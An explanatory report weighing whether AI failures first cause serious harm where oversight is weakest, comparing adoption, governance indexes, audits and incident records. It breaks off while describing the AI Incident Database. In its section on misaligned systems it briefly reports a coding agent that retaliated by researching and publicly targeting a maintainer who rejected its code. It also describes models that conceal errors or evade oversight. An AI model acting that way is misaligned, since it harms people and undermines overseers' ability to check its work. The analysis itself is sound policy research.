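# Will AI failures first cause serious harm where oversight is weakest?

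## What does it mean for AI use to outrun oversight?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who receives a welfare payment, which hospital patient needs a doctor soonest and what code goes into a company's software. All of these systems sometimes fail. Whether a failure hurts anybody depends a good deal on the oversight capacity of the institution or country using the system, meaning the staff, legal powers, access and money it has for finding, stopping and remedying AI failures. AI use outruns oversight where AI systems take on consequential decisions faster than that capacity grows.

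Few countries' oversight has kept pace with AI use. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, while over a billion people use conversational AI each week. But the countries and companies that use the most AI also tend to have the most people who can check it. That makes it hard to say where failing AI will first cause a serious incident, meaning an event or lasting pattern in which an AI system contributes to death, injury, large financial loss, or the wrongful denial of rights or services to many people.

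### Two expectations

The weak-oversight expectation is that serious harm will come first where checks are weakest. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that although AI may be less widespread in Africa than elsewhere, its risks there are no less urgent and "potentially more severe", because communities start with more vulnerabilities and fewer resources. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with a set of national AI strategies. They found that every country stressed development, but attention to safety was uneven and mostly shallow. They write that Africa is not unusual in this, but that limited regulatory capacity makes the gap "especially consequential" there.

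Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a model can pass every safety test in the country that built it and still do harm elsewhere. This is because safety rules rely on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Where those are missing, a company can disclose a fault without any action being taken.

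The rival view, the heavy-use expectation, is that serious harm will come first where people use the most AI, and the most capable AI. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, on tasks such as automating AI research, so any danger peculiar to those systems would start there. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's older theory of "normal accidents". It holds that major accidents are nearly unavoidable if people run complex, tightly coupled systems for long enough, because a fault in one part quickly upsets the next. If so, accidents should also come first among the heaviest users of AI, whose systems are more complex and run for more hours.

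Neither source quite claims that AI failures will first cause serious harm where oversight is weakest. The work on Africa discusses how bad the harm could be, not how early it will come. To conclude that it will come sooner there, one must also assume that enough AI is already in use there for failures to arise. Stix and colleagues do not compare AI companies with weakly overseen countries.

Oversight can also be weak in rich countries. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, writing about automated public services in the United States, describes the poor as test subjects in "low rights environments", a phrase quoted in a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Few people in these environments expect officials to explain or answer for what a system does. A rich country can also contain an AI company that few outsiders can see into. Companies often fix a released product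 when it goes wrong in public, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that purely internal use removes this pressure entirely. A serious incident inside such a company would therefore fit both expectations and do little to decide between them.

### Unreliable, misaligned and misused systems

An AI system is unreliable when it attempts the task people set it but gets it wrong too often, either overall or for certain people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intended. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes an incident involving a coding agent, a program that writes and submits software with little human approval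 at each step. After the maintainer of a software project rejected its contribution, the agent researched the maintainer and publicly targeted them. In deliberate misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user intends harm. Segun and colleagues report that fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams. Misuse raises questions of crime and policing that fall outside the comparison between the two expectations.

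The boundary between unreliable and misaligned systems is less clear than these examples suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) distinguishes them by what the system knows, in a very broad sense of "know". An agent running a power grid has made a mistake if it overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. A system is misaligned if it gives confident answers that pass human review even though it has the information that they are wrong.

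Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce AI mistakes about as well as it reduces human ones. (They also call severe harm from mistakes unlikely, but by "severe" they mean significant harm to humanity, which is far worse than a family losing its benefits.) Testing is a weaker defence against misalignment, because a misaligned system may give false information or conceal what it has done. So unreliable AI should do most of its damage where nobody runs ordinary tests, which supports the expectation that serious harm will come first where oversight is weakest. Misaligned AI could also evade oversight at a well-staffed organisation, and its worst failures seem more likely where the most autonomous systems operate.

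### Who can catch a failure

Interception means catching a failure before it does harm. The developer, the organisation that builds a system, has the earliest chance to do this, by testing the system before release and monitoring it afterwards. Automated monitoring can detect signs of failure across far more use than any human team could review, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), it misses some incidents, which come to light only if the people affected report them. The developer cannot monitor the use of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

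The deployer comes next. This is the hospital, ministry or firm that uses the system, and it can run a pilot, keep a person in charge of the final decision, or decline to use the system for some cases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Each hospital's medical team negotiates the thresholds at which the system raises an alert. This works as a check only if the team knows enough to set the thresholds well.

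Regulators and auditors are outside both organisations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard use "audit" only for a structured, independent examination of one system's data, behaviour or effects, with documented findings. A national AI strategy or a readiness score does not count. Regulators need legal backing, and the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 78% of responsible-AI frameworks in the Global South (roughly, the developing economies) were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

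Courts and the press usually act after a failure has begun. In Buenos Aires, civil-society groups challenged a facial recognition system that the law restricted to finding fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations documented queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2022. Nobody had stopped those searches when they were made. Courts, newspapers and campaign groups can still shorten how long a failure lasts.

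Several layers of oversight can catch far more failures than one. Suppose three layers each catch half of the failures that reach them, independently of one another. Then one failure in eight gets through (½ × ½ × ½), compared with one in two for a single layer. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this stacking "defence-in-depth". But real layers probably aren't fully independent. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A fault that the developer's tests missed will then pass the government's review too. AI agents also weaken oversight because they act directly on other systems, which gives people fewer chances to step in.

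### Three meanings of "first"

The first harm to happen, the first to be noticed and the first to become severe may be different harms in different countries.

One audit shows how wide the gap can be between the failures that occur and those that people notice. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, the auditing organisation behind *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, examined a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk, so that local childhood offices could decide whom to help. Its headline accuracy score was 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of children by risk. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had excluded them from both training and testing.

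Eticas delivered its report on the model's failures in March 2020, but the institutions that had commissioned it never released it. The public could not learn of the failures until 2026, when Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the findings without naming the country. They don't know whether anyone adopted the recommendations, and they assume the model is still running. Outsiders cannot trace what happened to the children the model missed, so it is unknown whether the failures became severe.

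Weak oversight lets more failures through and delays news of them. The first harm to be noticed could therefore occur in a country with an active press and busy courts, even if the first harm to happen occurs where oversight is weakest.

### A simple model of uncaught failures

The argument so far turns on three quantities: exposure, meaning how many consequential decisions or actions AI systems take in a place; how often they fail; and what share of the failures somebody intercepts. Over a given period,

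**uncaught failures = decisions × failure rate × (1 − share intercepted)**

The table compares two imaginary places, and all its numbers are invented. Place A uses a lot of AI and checks it well. Place B uses a tenth as much, on cases that suit the systems less well, and does little checking.

| | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
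| Failures per year | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share intercepted | 90% | 20% |
| Uncaught failures per year | 1,000 | 1,600 |

B has a fifth of A's failures but more uncaught ones, 1,600 compared with A's 1,000. If failures occur independently and at steady rates, the chance that the first uncaught failure happens in B equals B's share of the total, 1,600 out of 2,600, or about 62%. B is therefore only moderately more likely than A to have the first one. The odds would be even if B intercepted 50% of its failures instead of 20%, leaving 1,000 uncaught. They would also be even if A's interception rate fell only slightly, from 90% to 84%, leaving 1,600 uncaught.

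B's systems fail twice as often as A's, and their failures are eight times as likely to get through (80% against 10%), so a single decision in B is sixteen times as likely to end in an uncaught failure. A makes only ten times as many decisions, so the first uncaught failure is likelier to happen in B. If A made twenty times as many, the first would more likely happen in A, even though each person in B would still face sixteen times the risk per decision. People who argue about this topic easily confuse where AI is most dangerous to the individual with where harm first occurs.

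At these rates, an uncaught failure would occur in A or B about every three and a half hours, but most are trivial. Where the first *serious* one is likely to occur depends on the number of uncaught failures in each place multiplied by the chance that any one is serious. If that chance were more than 1.6 times as high in A as in B, perhaps because A gives its agents control of more valuable systems, the first serious failure would be more likely in A. The odds would shift further towards B if people there had no savings and nowhere to appeal.

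Harm also grows the longer a fault goes uncorrected. Suppose the same fault causes all the uncaught failures in both places, and A finds and fixes it within a month while B takes two years. A then has about 83 uncaught failures before the fix and B has 3,200. B's yearly rate is only 1.6 times A's, but its total is nearly 39 times as high. Courts and newspapers intercepted no failures, but if they are the reason A acted quickly, they account for much of that difference.

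The model's weakest assumption is that failures are independent. Software repeats its errors, so a flawed eligibility formula will wrongly refuse every household of the same type, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together. Suppose B's 1,600 uncaught failures come in four batches of 400, while A's 1,000 come one at a time. The first uncaught failure would then almost certainly happen in A, which has 1,000 of the 1,004 separate events, but the first to affect hundreds of people at once would happen in B.

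## Where is AI being used, and by whom?

The number of uncaught AI failures in a country depends on how much AI the country uses and how well people check that AI. There seems to be no worldwide count of consequential decisions made by AI systems. The closest substitute is Microsoft's series of estimates of how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or image generator, in a given period.

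Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between January and March 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's second-quarter figures, released in September and reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), were 28.8% in the North, 16.2% in the South and 18.8% worldwide. The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

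| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 |

The gap in generative AI use between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio has hardly changed. A working-age person in the North was 1.75 times as likely to use generative AI as one in the South in early 2025, and 1.78 times as likely in the second quarter of 2026. Use grew by about a quarter in both regions over that period.

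The averages also hide a lot of overlap between countries. The South African outlet IT-Online reported that South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies in the first quarter of 2026, at 23.1%. Japan ranked 48th. The United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, ranked 21st at 31.3%, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%.

### Most users live in the Global South

Fewer people per head use AI in the South, but far more people live there. The averages are enough to work out how the users divide between the two regions. (This calculation is not Microsoft's own.) If *n* is the North's share of the world's working-age population, then

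**28.8*n* + 16.2(1 − *n*) = 18.8**

which gives *n* ≈ 0.206, or about 21%. So out of every 1,000 working-age people in the world, about 206 live in the North, and 59 of them use generative AI. The other 794 live in the South, and 129 of them use it. That puts 129 of the 188 users, or 68%, in the South. Rounding in the published averages could move this figure to anywhere between 67% and 70%, and the earlier periods in the table give much the same answer.

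The two thirds of users in the southern group may not all live under weak oversight, because countries in that group, such as China and Zambia, have very different regulators. The group must include China, because the North would otherwise hold far more than a fifth of the world's working-age people. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's series, estimated that China had more than 195 million AI users by mid-2025, the most of any country.

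Users in the South may also use AI less. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's Claude models, compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Use per head was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. But Microsoft estimates that in mid-2025 a person in Singapore was only about four times as likely as a person in India to use AI at all. The comparison is rough, because Indians may prefer other AI products to Claude, but it suggests that the South's share of AI *use* is smaller than its share of AI *users*.

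### How far to trust the estimates

Microsoft does not ask people whether they use AI. It starts with the usage data that Windows computers send back unless their owners opt out. Misra and colleagues work out what share of these users visited one of a list of AI services, leaving out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month. They then scale the result up to the whole working-age population:

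**AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor**

The last factor is meant to account for use on phones, based on the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country, with a correction for people who use AI on both. This assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use. The assumption matters most in poorer countries, where fewer people own a computer and a small sample of Windows users represents everyone else.

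Misra and colleagues blend a country's own figure with the global average when few people there share their data. If 40% of the observed users in a country use AI, the global average is 20%, and people there share data at half the average rate, the paper's formula gives 30%. This blending particularly affects parts of Europe, and it probably makes some countries with heavy AI use look closer to average than they are.

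Some countries have no estimate of their own. In the mid-2025 data, Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, has the same figure as Niger and Liberia, 8.71%, because all three receive a regional average. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that Microsoft counts someone who visited a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it every day.

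Even the total number of users is uncertain. Microsoft's 18.8% implies about one billion, but the World Bank's *Making AI work* (2026) puts monthly users at over three billion.

If the North's figure is right, most users would live there only if the South's true usage rate were below about 7.5%, less than half of Microsoft's estimate of 16.2%. An error that large is possible for a single country with poor data, but less likely for the South as a whole, especially since the method probably misses some people whose only device is a phone.

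Much of the difference between the regions comes from internet access. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter figures by these numbers suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI, which lowers the ratio between the regions from 1.8 to 1.3. Misra and colleagues found that in the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, among those with their own estimates, an average of 23% of people online used AI, slightly more than the 20% in other countries. In Zambia, 12% of all working-age people used AI, compared with 34% of those online.

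These last figures deserve some caution because Misra and colleagues set a minimum value for the device factor to avoid implausibly low results, which raises the estimates for countries with very few computers. People who already have internet access in a poor country are also likely to be richer and better educated than those who will get it next. Still, exposure in these countries could grow quickly as more people come online, whether or not their regulators hire more staff.

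### Use by governments

The measures above mostly cover people who choose to use a chatbot, and who can ignore a bad recipe it gives them. AI can also harm people who have never used it. If a welfare model wrongly scores a family as too rich for help, the family can't ignore the result and may not know that the model exists. The model is also not among the services Microsoft tracks.

Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, so governments there already use automated systems widely. The count alone is a poor measure of how many people are exposed, because one system may sort a few hundred forms while another scores a large part of the population. The childhood model in the unnamed Latin American country covered 3.9 million children. If it scored all of them every month, it would produce nearly 47 million scores a year, although officials would act on only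 a small part of them. A single faulty model could therefore affect millions of people even in a country with few chatbot users.

AI use by public servants also follows a different pattern from use by the public. In 2026 the research firm Public First published an index of public-sector AI adoption, drawing on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. India, South Africa, Brazil and Saudi Arabia scored above France and Germany. Among the general working-age population, the order is reversed. In Microsoft's data for mid-2025, France had one of the five highest rates of AI use in the world, at 40.9%, compared with 14.2% in India and 15.6% in Brazil.

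This is probably the best evidence that some governments with less oversight capacity are adopting AI quickly, but it is indirect. The index covers things like training and enthusiasm as well as use. Its samples average only about 330 people per country, so small differences mean little. The survey also can't show how many decisions about citizens AI now makes or shapes, and a public servant using a model to decide a claim is much more consequential than one drafting an email with a chatbot.

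Spending plans give some idea of where AI use will grow. Brazil's national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 set aside about 23 billion reais (around $4 billion), including about 1.8 billion for improving public services and about 0.1 billion for regulation and governance. In 2024, India's government approved about 104 billion rupees (around $1.25 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission, with only about 0.2% for the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the programme. These figures understate what the two countries spend on oversight, because existing regulators have their own budgets, but they suggest that the new money is mainly for building and using AI.

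In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026), the World Bank advises developing countries to use AI in public services, adapt cheap, task-specific systems to local needs, and manage the risks. It also lists weak institutions among the obstacles to adoption. If weak institutions do slow adoption, they limit exposure in the places least able to catch failures. That would count against the expectation that serious harm will come first where oversight is weakest. But weak institutions may not slow the adoption of a simple scoring model, which a ministry can buy from a contractor and run on data it already has.

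### Who hands over whole tasks?

How people use AI affects how many failures they catch. Someone who works through a task with a chatbot, correcting it along the way, has more chances to notice a mistake than someone who hands over the whole task and sees only the result.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that people in countries with low use of Claude hand over whole tasks more often than people in countries with high use. The difference remained after Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks in each country. The mix matters because programmers often ask for a finished piece of code, and coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

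It is unclear what else might explain the difference. The first people to take up a tool may be unusually confident with it, in which case the difference should shrink as use spreads. Users in poorer countries may also have less time for each task, or fewer colleagues to share it with. If that's the reason, the difference could last, and it would weaken interception in the same places where regulators are weak.

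The finding is limited as evidence about harm. It covers one company's product and is more than a year old. The editions of the index are also hard to compare, because Anthropic (2026) added a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude to the January edition, and the June 2026 edition introduced a new way of classifying what each conversation produces. Finally, the finding is about the share of tasks that people hand over, not the number. Claude use per head is 17 times as high in Singapore as in India, so Singaporeans almost certainly hand over more tasks per head, even if Indians hand over a much larger share.

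### AI agents and open-weight models

For AI agents, however, the available evidence points to technology companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This counts only interactive agents, which employees work with directly. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

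Anthropic has more people who understand AI than almost any government does, but they still can't read all the output. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the place with strong oversight lost its advantage when its interception rate fell from 90% to 84%. A company that adds agents faster than reviewers could see a drop that large without cutting any of its checks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic's monitoring tools make up for the limited human review.

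One company that builds AI agents isn't typical, but wider figures are available from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share and edit code. Microsoft reports that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. They increased 28-fold in ten months, while the share of people using generative AI grew by less than a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft gives only a worldwide total for agents, so we can't tell how many of these changes came from countries with weak oversight. Software also crosses borders easily, so a hospital in Ghana may depend on code that an agent wrote for a company in California.

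The use of open-weight models is even harder to trace. The best available clue is how widely people use the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. The chatbot is free, and Chinese firms such as Huawei promoted it in African markets. American services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek is most popular.

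These figures show where people use DeepSeek's own service, but they leave out copies of its model that other organisations run on their own computers. If a ministry built a benefits assistant on such a copy, its use would not count towards DeepSeek's market share.

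## Which countries and institutions can check the AI they use?

A ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to catch the model's mistakes itself. Few ministries publish anything about how well they do this. Researchers who compare countries therefore mostly count what is public, such as laws, strategies and new official bodies.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of this kind. Experts in 135 countries used public evidence to answer up to 382 questions about their government's AI rules, its steps to carry them out, and the role of civil-society groups. A separate team reviewed the answers. The data cover November 2023 to the end of September 2025, so they leave out newer laws and agencies.

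### Rules on paper and rules in use

The index scores each country out of 100 and tracks 17 policy topics, such as children's rights, human oversight and public procurement. A country covers a topic if it has adopted any law, strategy or guideline on it, binding or not.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55 | 27 |
| Average number of topics covered, out of 17 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
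| Share of that coverage that is binding | 58% | 22% |
| Share with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |

Multiplying the rows shows that the average northern country has binding rules on about six of the 17 topics and the average southern country on about one, a starker difference than in the scores.

Some of the North's lead comes from rules that do not yet apply. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which a country had gained binding rules on a topic since the 2024 edition, and credit 51 of them to the European Union's AI Act. But most of the Act's provisions did not yet apply in early 2026, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey of governments by an organisation of mostly rich countries.

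The standard for "evidence of implementation" is also low, because a workshop was enough to count. Worldwide, researchers found such evidence in 55% of the cases where a country covered a topic. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body (29 in another passage of the index), and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Training may help officials spot a bad result, but it doesn't give anyone the power to switch off a failing system.

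Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose the algorithms it uses, and none of the 39 African countries in the index does. This is probably the most important gap for catching failures, because journalists and courts can hardly investigate a model they don't know the government is using.

### What the scores leave out

At best, a high score on the index means that somebody is in a position to notice an AI failure. The index does not assess actual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies, so a welfare office in a country that scores 70 may still use a model that wrongly rejects families, and a hospital in a country that scores 20 may test its one AI system carefully.

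Even that is uncertain, because AI rules and government action make up only 60% of the score. Civil-society activity makes up 10%, and the other 30% comes from general conditions such as the rule of law, data protection and the share of low-carbon energy. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy but 18.6 overall. Nigeria, at 45.9, is just ahead of New Zealand, at 45.8, because its higher score for AI policy (51 against 30) offsets its lower score for general conditions (42 against 84). If an AI model used for welfare benefits went wrong in both countries, New Zealand's courts and public services might well catch the problem sooner.

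A government's own dangerous uses of AI, such as mass facial recognition, reduce its score by a tenth at most. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a government that commits serious violations can still score fairly well.

The regional averages hide large differences too. Brazil scored 63, ahead of the United States at 53, while Kenya scored 40 and Bangladesh 20.

### How often does anyone examine a working system?

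Audits are more direct evidence of oversight than laws, because an auditor has to examine a particular system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published audits and assessments of AI in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, excluding those that developers did on their own products. They found fewer than twenty from the past ten years, and only ten to fifteen under their strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In India, three academic audits tested commercial face- or speech-recognition services, not systems the government was using.

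The total depends on how assessments are counted. A university laboratory in Chile has published short summaries of its assessments of more than a dozen public-sector models, and counting each one separately would probably bring the total above twenty. Eticas's thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia could also be included. But even forty would be very few compared with the 234 public-sector algorithms documented in Latin America.

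By contrast, Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance (services such as testing, auditing and certifying AI) in the United Kingdom, 84 of which specialised in it. The comparison is limited because it sets a count of firms against a count of published audits. The number of firms doesn't show how often they audit important systems. Many may do little auditing, and what they do may stay private. In a separate survey of people who described themselves as working in the field, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit.

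Eticas also has a stake in the conclusion. Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, and the paper recommends that funders require independent evaluations, which would create work for auditors. Still, the paper names most of the cases it counts, so a sceptic could refute its claim that so few audits exist by producing a few dozen more. This makes the claim easier to trust than the paper's explanation of why there are so few.

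### Why AI safety institutes do not fill the gap

Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test the most capable AI models. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the institutes' mandates cover dangers such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, loss of human control and election interference, but do not include monitoring systems after release or measuring what happens to the people those systems score.

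Safety institutes' testing leaves out systems like the childhood risk model that Eticas audited. The institutes would have had no reason to look at it, because it was a statistical model built from government records and had none of the abilities they worry about. Even when a ministry builds a chatbot on a model that an institute has tested, the test will not show whether the ministry has loaded last year's benefit rules.

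Only two of the eleven members of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya and Singapore, are in the Global South. Segun and colleagues reported in 2025 that no African country yet had a dedicated AI safety institute, and that only 26.8% of the states they measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

An institute's location may matter little for the dangers it does study. If testers in London find that a widely used model deceives its users, and the developer fixes it, users in Dhaka benefit too. So the institutes give every country some protection against misaligned AI but very little against unreliable AI. Rich countries' institutes have the same gap in their mandates, but those countries usually have other layers of scrutiny. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that much of the South has no such layers.

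### Bangladesh's missing regulators

In January 2026, Bangladesh's interim government published a draft national AI policy that is, on paper, close to European law. According to *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026), the draft bans real-time biometric surveillance in public places and the "social scoring" of citizens. It sorts other uses of AI by risk, requires impact assessments for the riskiest, and lets people contest automated decisions and have a human review them.

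But the agency meant to coordinate all this was not yet operating, and the independent oversight committee needed an Act of Parliament that nobody had drafted. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, count seven proposed regulatory bodies. They expect the new data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of whom have no background in machine learning. By comparison, the EU's AI Office has around 140 staff, and the member states have their own regulators.

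Major government databases in Bangladesh also can't exchange data. That would make it harder, even for a skilled auditor, to compare a benefits model's refusals with other records and see whether it had rejected people who qualified.

Bangladesh's AI policy has been delayed. In February, a senior official told reporters that he hoped to have it in place that month (Hossain, 2026, *Bangladesh pledges maiden AI policy at DCO General Assembly in Kuwait*). In July, under a newly elected government, the responsible minister said that Bangladesh was still preparing it (The Financial Express, 2026). Almost nothing came of the detailed roadmaps in the country's 2019–2020 AI strategy, which is a discouraging precedent.

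A change of government would delay policy anywhere, so Bangladesh alone would be a harsh test. But countries with older policies have had similar trouble. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023 that promised a Responsible AI Office, and by April 2026 Chowdhury and Das could report only that the office still did not exist. Rwanda approved a policy in 2023 that needed $76.5 million over five years, and had raised $1.2 million by the end of that year, less than 2%. (It may have raised more since.)

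Bangladesh has one binding law that mentions AI, a 2025 ordinance that makes it a crime to use digital tools for sexual harassment, child abuse material and certain kinds of false information. The state can use it to punish people who misuse AI, but it would not help a family wrongly rejected because of a faulty model.

### Unchecked agencies in rich countries

Rich countries also adopt AI before they have ways to check it. In the OECD survey, 35 of 36 member governments used AI somewhere in their work. Far fewer had the controls that would catch a failing system:

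| Control | Governments, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Central help with buying AI | 21 |
| Mandatory risk assessment before use | 14 |
| Internal committee that reviews AI use | 12 |
| Audits after a system is in use | 11 |
| Measurement of the effects of any AI use | 10 |
| Public register of algorithms | 6 |

Thirty of the 36 governments had an oversight or advisory body for AI. In 27 of those 30 governments, these bodies wrote guidelines or codes of conduct, while auditing and enforcement were less common. Governments reported the figures themselves, for 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part, and some members, such as Colombia and Mexico, belong to the South in the Global Index. Several governments have added controls since.

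A country may have a control that some of its agencies don't use. The Dutch public register lists over 1,300 algorithms, and the British one lists 131. The United Kingdom has nearly four times as many people as the Netherlands, so the difference probably reflects what agencies report more than what they use.

A national survey is also an unreliable guide to local agencies, which often make the decisions that matter most to poor people. Canada has one of the strictest systems in the survey. Federal departments must assess an automated decision system before using it and publish the result. But this rule does not cover the provinces, which run most hospitals and welfare programmes, or cities. A Canadian on social assistance may therefore depend on whatever checks the province or city has adopted.

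New York City went further than most local governments by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the law did so, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The law seems to have lacked enforcement, even though the city has plenty of lawyers, programmers and auditors.

EU governments have had trouble with enforcement too. They had until August 2025 to name the bodies that would enforce the AI Act, but Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the 27 had formally done so. Such a delay is less dangerous in a rich country than in Bangladesh, because people in rich countries can often turn to an existing regulator or court.

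### Skill, money or bargaining power?

Researchers largely agree that oversight is weaker in most of the Global South, but they disagree about why. The cause affects how long the weakness will last. A government that only needs money for audits could improve its oversight within a year or two, but one that must train a generation of specialists would need much longer.

Many people assume that the problem is a lack of skill. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) defends a broad version of this view, arguing that a country's capability is the main explanation for how it governs AI because it limits the policies the country can realistically choose. Capability here includes institutions, skilled people, computing power, research and investment. Bangladesh's dozen borrowed officials fit this account well.

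Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that people become auditors when somebody pays for audits, and that almost nobody with power over these systems now has to examine them or pay for it. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in international development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. Eticas completed its own audits and assessments in the Global South with small teams and modest budgets.

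That record is weaker evidence than it seems. An auditor sees only the projects that somebody paid for, and Eticas says its work is cheap because it has already done several hundred audits and assessments elsewhere. A new team in Dhaka would not have that experience. The paper also calls state capacity "the binding constraint" in a heading, and describes institutions without the staff or mandate to respond to a system's output. An audit at such an institution may change nothing, whoever paid for it.

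Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, rejects the skill explanation for another reason. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, he argues that southern governments lack bargaining power because they must regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace. A foreign supplier may hold all the documentation for a system, and a small market gives it little reason to share. Companies can also influence the rules. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy, which drew on a Google report recommending the kind of cloud services that Google sells. Iluobe and Selvan doubt that a shortage of money alone explains why African governments neglect safety, and suggest that large technology firms help decide which issues get priority.

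Bargaining power can't explain everything, though. Dhar cites Peru's binding AI law as proof that southern governments have the legal skill to regulate. The law also shows that dependence on foreign technology does not prevent them from doing so. And a government needs no bargaining power to publish a list of the algorithms it uses or to release an audit it already has, such as the unpublished audit of the childhood model.

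The reason an AI system goes unchecked probably depends on the kind of system. When a government builds a scoring model from its own records, it controls the data and the decisions, so if it fails to check the model, the reason is a lack of staff, money or willingness. When a chatbot or AI agent runs on a foreign company's model, even a willing and well-staffed regulator may be unable to see how the system works or get it changed. Governments could therefore get better at catching the failures of their own welfare models while still depending almost as much on foreign developers to catch the failures of AI agents.

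## Can incident records show where harm comes first?

Three public databases collect AI failures from around the world, but they may not show where AI does serious harm first. They include only harms that somebody has made public, which happens much more often in some countries than in others. American cases dominate at least one of the databases.

### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, is modeled on the accident records that helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. A small group submits most of the reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors.

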